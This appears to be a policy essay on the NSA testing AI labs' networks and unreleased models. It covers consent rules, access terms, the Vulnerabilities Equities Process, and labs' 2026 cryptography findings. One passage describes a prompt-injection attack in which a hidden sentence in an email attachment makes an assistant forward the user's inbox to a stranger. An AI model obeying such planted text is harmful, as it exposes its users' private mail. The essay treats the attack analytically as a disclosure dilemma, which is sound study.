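Executive Order 12333 relaxes its rules for information that people agree to provide. Section 2.3 requires agencies' procedures to permit "collection, retention, and dissemination" of information "collected with the consent of the person concerned". Unless a lab sets conditions, consenting to collection therefore also makes it easier for the agency to keep and share the information.

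Consent also affects what counts as surveillance. The order defines electronic surveillance as acquiring a nonpublic communication without the consent of a party to it. If an engineer forwards an internal chat to an NSA tester, the tester's receipt of it isn't electronic surveillance. Section 2.4 restricts "unconsented physical searches", so an NSA team can search a lab's server room if the lab consents.

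The Defense Department's 2016 manual defines consent as a person's or organization's agreement to an action that affects them. Consent can be spoken, and it can be implied if there was adequate notice. If a lab's login screen warns that government testers may monitor the network, an agency lawyer could argue that everyone who logs in has consented. A lab that invites a team in without writing down the limits may struggle to show later that it refused anything.

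A lab can consent for itself, but it may not be able to consent for the employees and customers whose names appear in its files. The usual rules should still protect the Americans among them. But section 2.3 also permits agencies to collect information "arising out of a lawful personnel, physical, or communications security investigation", and a review of a lab's defenses might count as one.

Courts generally treat a search that goes beyond what the owner agreed to as a search without consent. If a lab lets an NSA team test one cluster of servers in Texas, the team can't also search the payroll system. But while testing that cluster, the team might learn how the lab stores its model weights and describe this to a colleague in signals intelligence. The US-person rules may well allow that conversation. If anything forbids it, the lab's terms for giving the team access probably do.

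### The terms of access

Section 3(b) of the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) names six protections for developers who share a covered model before release. It requires them to be "appropriate" but doesn't define any of them, and the White House hasn't published the framework that might. A lab negotiating its own terms could interpret them like this:

| Protection | What a strict term would require | What could happen without it |
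|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only named assessors see the lab's material | Intelligence officers read it too |
| Cybersecurity | The agency keeps the model on an isolated system | A foreign service steals the government's copy |
| Insider risk | The agency vets and monitors everyone with access | A contractor walks out with the files |
| Intellectual property | The agency does not reuse the lab's methods | A rival supplier learns them from the government |
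| Use | The agency uses what it learns only for the assessment | The agency uses it to plan collection or attacks |
| Nondisclosure | The agency does not pass the material on | Other agencies or allies receive it |

The limit on use matters most for the conflict of interest, because it could keep an assessor's findings out of the agency's intelligence work. The order limits the government's early access to 30 days but doesn't require the agency to delete its notes afterwards.

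Section 3(b) covers only models. A lab that let the NSA attack its network would probably have to negotiate separate terms.

A contract with good terms could protect a lab better than the US-person rules do, because it can cover a British subsidiary, an engineer on a visa and a server in Norway by naming them. But if the agency broke those terms, the lab would have to sue under the contract, since the order creates no right that a developer can enforce. The lab would first have to discover the breach, and courts sometimes dismiss contract claims that they can't decide without exposing state secrets.

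The lab may also have limited bargaining power, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms suggests.

### A flaw that foreign targets share

Suppose an NSA team is testing a Texas lab's defenses with the lab's permission. Each server has a small management chip that lets technicians control it remotely. The team finds that a malformed message to the chip gives an attacker control of the server and access to the model weights. Many server makers buy the chip's firmware (its built-in software) from the same supplier, and a Chinese military research institute uses the same firmware.

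If the team tells the lab about the flaw, the lab will tell the supplier, which will issue a fix to all its customers. The institute will probably install the fix within months, and the NSA will lose a way into the institute's systems. If the team leaves the flaw out of its report, the NSA can use it against the institute, but the lab's weights stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

The agency doesn't target a US person in either case. It obtained the information with consent, so it could obey every collection rule and still have to choose between the lab's security and its own intelligence work.

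The agency could compromise by advising the lab to put the management chips on an isolated network, without explaining why. That would make the lab much safer. But other American companies with the same firmware would remain exposed, and a lab that thought the advice was routine might put it off for a year.

A model test can raise the same problem. Suppose the NSA is testing an unreleased model that reads and sends e-mail for its users. The testers find that a hidden sentence in an attachment makes the model forward the user's inbox to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. A foreign ministry plans to use the model. If the testers tell the lab, it can train the model to resist the attack. If they don't, the NSA may be able to read the ministry's mail, but so may any criminal who finds the same sentence.

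The lab is worst off when the NSA already knows about a flaw. A contract might require the assessors to report everything they find, but that wouldn't clearly cover a flaw their colleagues had discovered earlier. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to separate the people involved, so the agency might keep its assessors from learning which flaws the intelligence side is using. The assessors could then honestly give the lab a clean report even though the flaw was still there.

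If a flaw gives an attacker direct access to the model weights, the national interest in AI leadership should favor telling the lab. But many flaws help with only one stage of a longer attack, and for those the agency could more easily persuade itself that the lab is safe enough.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests. The White House published the current charter in November 2017, after keeping one flaw secret had led to serious harm. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company, and by then thieves had obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many organizations hadn't installed it by May, when the WannaCry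 attack used the leaked tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

When an agency learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known, it must report the flaw to a secretariat and recommend disclosing or restricting it. Other agencies generally have five business days to respond. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement among themselves, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it aims to tell the supplier within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

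The board has members from the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. This gives votes to departments with an interest in American networks and trade. But the NSA, one of the agencies most likely to want to keep a flaw secret, runs the secretariat.

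The charter groups the board's criteria under four headings, which would apply to the Texas firmware roughly as follows:

- **Defense:** how many Americans use the firmware, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a fix. The lab's weights would weigh heavily in favor of disclosure.
- **Intelligence and operations:** what the NSA could learn from the Chinese institute, and whether it has another way in.
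- **Commerce:** how the supplier and the lab would react if they discovered that the government had known.
- **International relations:** how allies that use the same servers would react.

The board can also choose something between full disclosure and silence, such as sending out protective advice that doesn't reveal the flaw.

The process doesn't cover misconfigured equipment, so if a lab had given too many people access to the weights, the charter wouldn't require the NSA to submit that for review. Flaws that involve sensitive operations or agreements with partners can also bypass the normal review, in which case the agency records them internally and reports them to the board's chair. The charter gives a nondisclosure agreement as an example of such an agreement, so a badly drafted one between a lab and the NSA, meant to protect the lab, could keep a flaw out of the process and delay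 a warning to the supplier.

The government has published little about how many flaws it discloses. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Reuters pointed out that this figure didn't show whether the agency had used the flaws before disclosing them. The first official annual count became public in early 2025, when the journalist Kim Zetter reported on a document showing that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had withheld in earlier years. The document didn't give the number still withheld, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share it discloses.

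The 2017 charter still appears to be in force, but it is White House policy, so a president could change it without Congress. A 2017 bill to put the process into law failed. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (December 2026), the privacy researcher Soghoian described the process's balance between secrecy and safety as "tilted". Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the process or require the NSA to tell the Treasury-led vulnerability clearinghouse what it discovers while testing a model.

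### The labs' discoveries in cryptography

In 2026 several labs told the NSA about a weakness far more widespread than a flaw in one supplier's firmware. Most secure internet connections rely on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a secret key. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A faster way to solve either would help the NSA read foreign messages but also help foreign services read American ones.

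The labs and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal it.

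VandeHei could not say whether all the labs had complied. Reuters reported the same day that all three had paused at the NSA's request (republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's came to a near standstill in November. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the New York Times had reported that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

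The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the faster move. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

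None of these statements identified the weakness. The next day, NIST (2026), which sets civilian cryptography standards, expressed confidence in its post-quantum methods but didn't name any method that was affected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's technical guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that doesn't need a quantum computer. Soghoian also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers can call a method broken when it is weaker than its designers intended, even if it is still impractical to attack.

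The secrecy led to a week of mixed messages, described in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

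More restrictions may follow the pause. Reuters' sources said that the NSA had sent the companies proposed rules. Under these rules, people doing sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry would need government security clearances, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. The rules would also limit customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters couldn't determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Constantin (2026) noted in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the export of encryption software and largely failed.

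### Protecting its own advantage or protecting the public

The NSA could have been guarding its code-breaking advantage when it asked the labs to stop looking for weaknesses. No report mentions a pause in its own search. If it sees findings first, it will have some time to use each one before anyone else can fix it. Its record also makes people suspicious, because documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that it had promoted a standard for generating random numbers whose output it could predict. NIST withdrew the standard the next year. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the new weaknesses, which the labs say "have always existed", but only people with access to classified information could answer.

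It could also show a security agency limiting a serious danger. Criminals and foreign governments could use a working attack on a common cipher immediately, while replacing the cipher everywhere takes years. Keeping the details secret in the meantime is normal practice for software flaws. The NSA also warned the public. VandeHei said the warning came sooner than the companies expected, and called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". The warning could make the NSA's own spying harder, because foreign targets can read it too and change their encryption.

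The public warning is good evidence that the NSA did not want to keep the weakness to itself, but weaker evidence that it put defense first throughout. The agency's December 2 announcement noted that adversaries collect encrypted data now to decrypt later, and the NSA can do the same with foreign messages. A new attack would help it read old intercepts even after everyone had changed ciphers. The labs began reporting in the summer, but the warning came in December. The government may have needed those months to check the mathematics and prepare guidance, or it may have found the delay useful. Outsiders can't tell which without the dates that the companies are withholding.

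The labs' position is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. Yet the joint statement defends such research as best practice and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the sources in Geo News said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

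A clearance rule would hurt foreign researchers most. Some already risk having the government classify their own work and forbid them to see it.

The US-person limits played no part, because the labs volunteered their discoveries and the NSA didn't need to intercept anything. The NSA learned of weaknesses that could help it read foreign communications, and gained influence over when the public would hear about them. An agency with both missions has a conflict of interest in deciding how long the public should wait, even if it decides well, so the fifth premise is too narrow.

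### How anyone would notice an omission

Executive Order 14409 calls for officials to share the results of the classified tests with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In a June 26 letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) read this as letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate. The order doesn't clearly give the director that power, since the decision it assigns to the director seems to be about which models count as covered. But it doesn't require anyone to give a lab its complete results either.

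Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser about a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI keep working alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible". His main concern was American competitiveness. CAISI's public reports had, for example, exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. No reply seems to be public.

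In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expects participating companies to learn their own scores, though developers without security clearances might not. She also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Congress's intelligence committees can still ask questions under their existing powers, but they need to know what to ask about.

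CAISI's reports would have helped outsiders notice a problem. If the NSA called a model safe and CAISI published a worrying result, researchers could ask why the two differed. A lab could still learn something from its own checks, though each has a weakness:

- **Planted flaws:** The lab can hide some known weaknesses in its network before the test and see whether the report mentions them. This would catch a careless or lenient assessor, but the lab can't plant a supplier's flaw that it doesn't know about.
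- **Recordings:** The lab can log everything the testers do. The logs might reveal an attack that the report left out, but they wouldn't show that a tester recognized a firmware version and kept quiet.
- **Another assessor:** A commercial team might find something that the NSA left out. The NSA could say that it had missed the flaw, and often that would be true.
- **Cleared employees:** Staff with clearances might be able to read the full findings, but they couldn't freely explain them to the uncleared engineers who would have to make the repairs.

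The lab might learn of the omission years later, if someone else discovered the firmware flaw and the supplier announced it. The lab could then search its old logs for signs that the NSA's testers had exploited the flaw. If it found none, it still wouldn't know whether the agency had known about the flaw at the time, because the answer would be in classified records.
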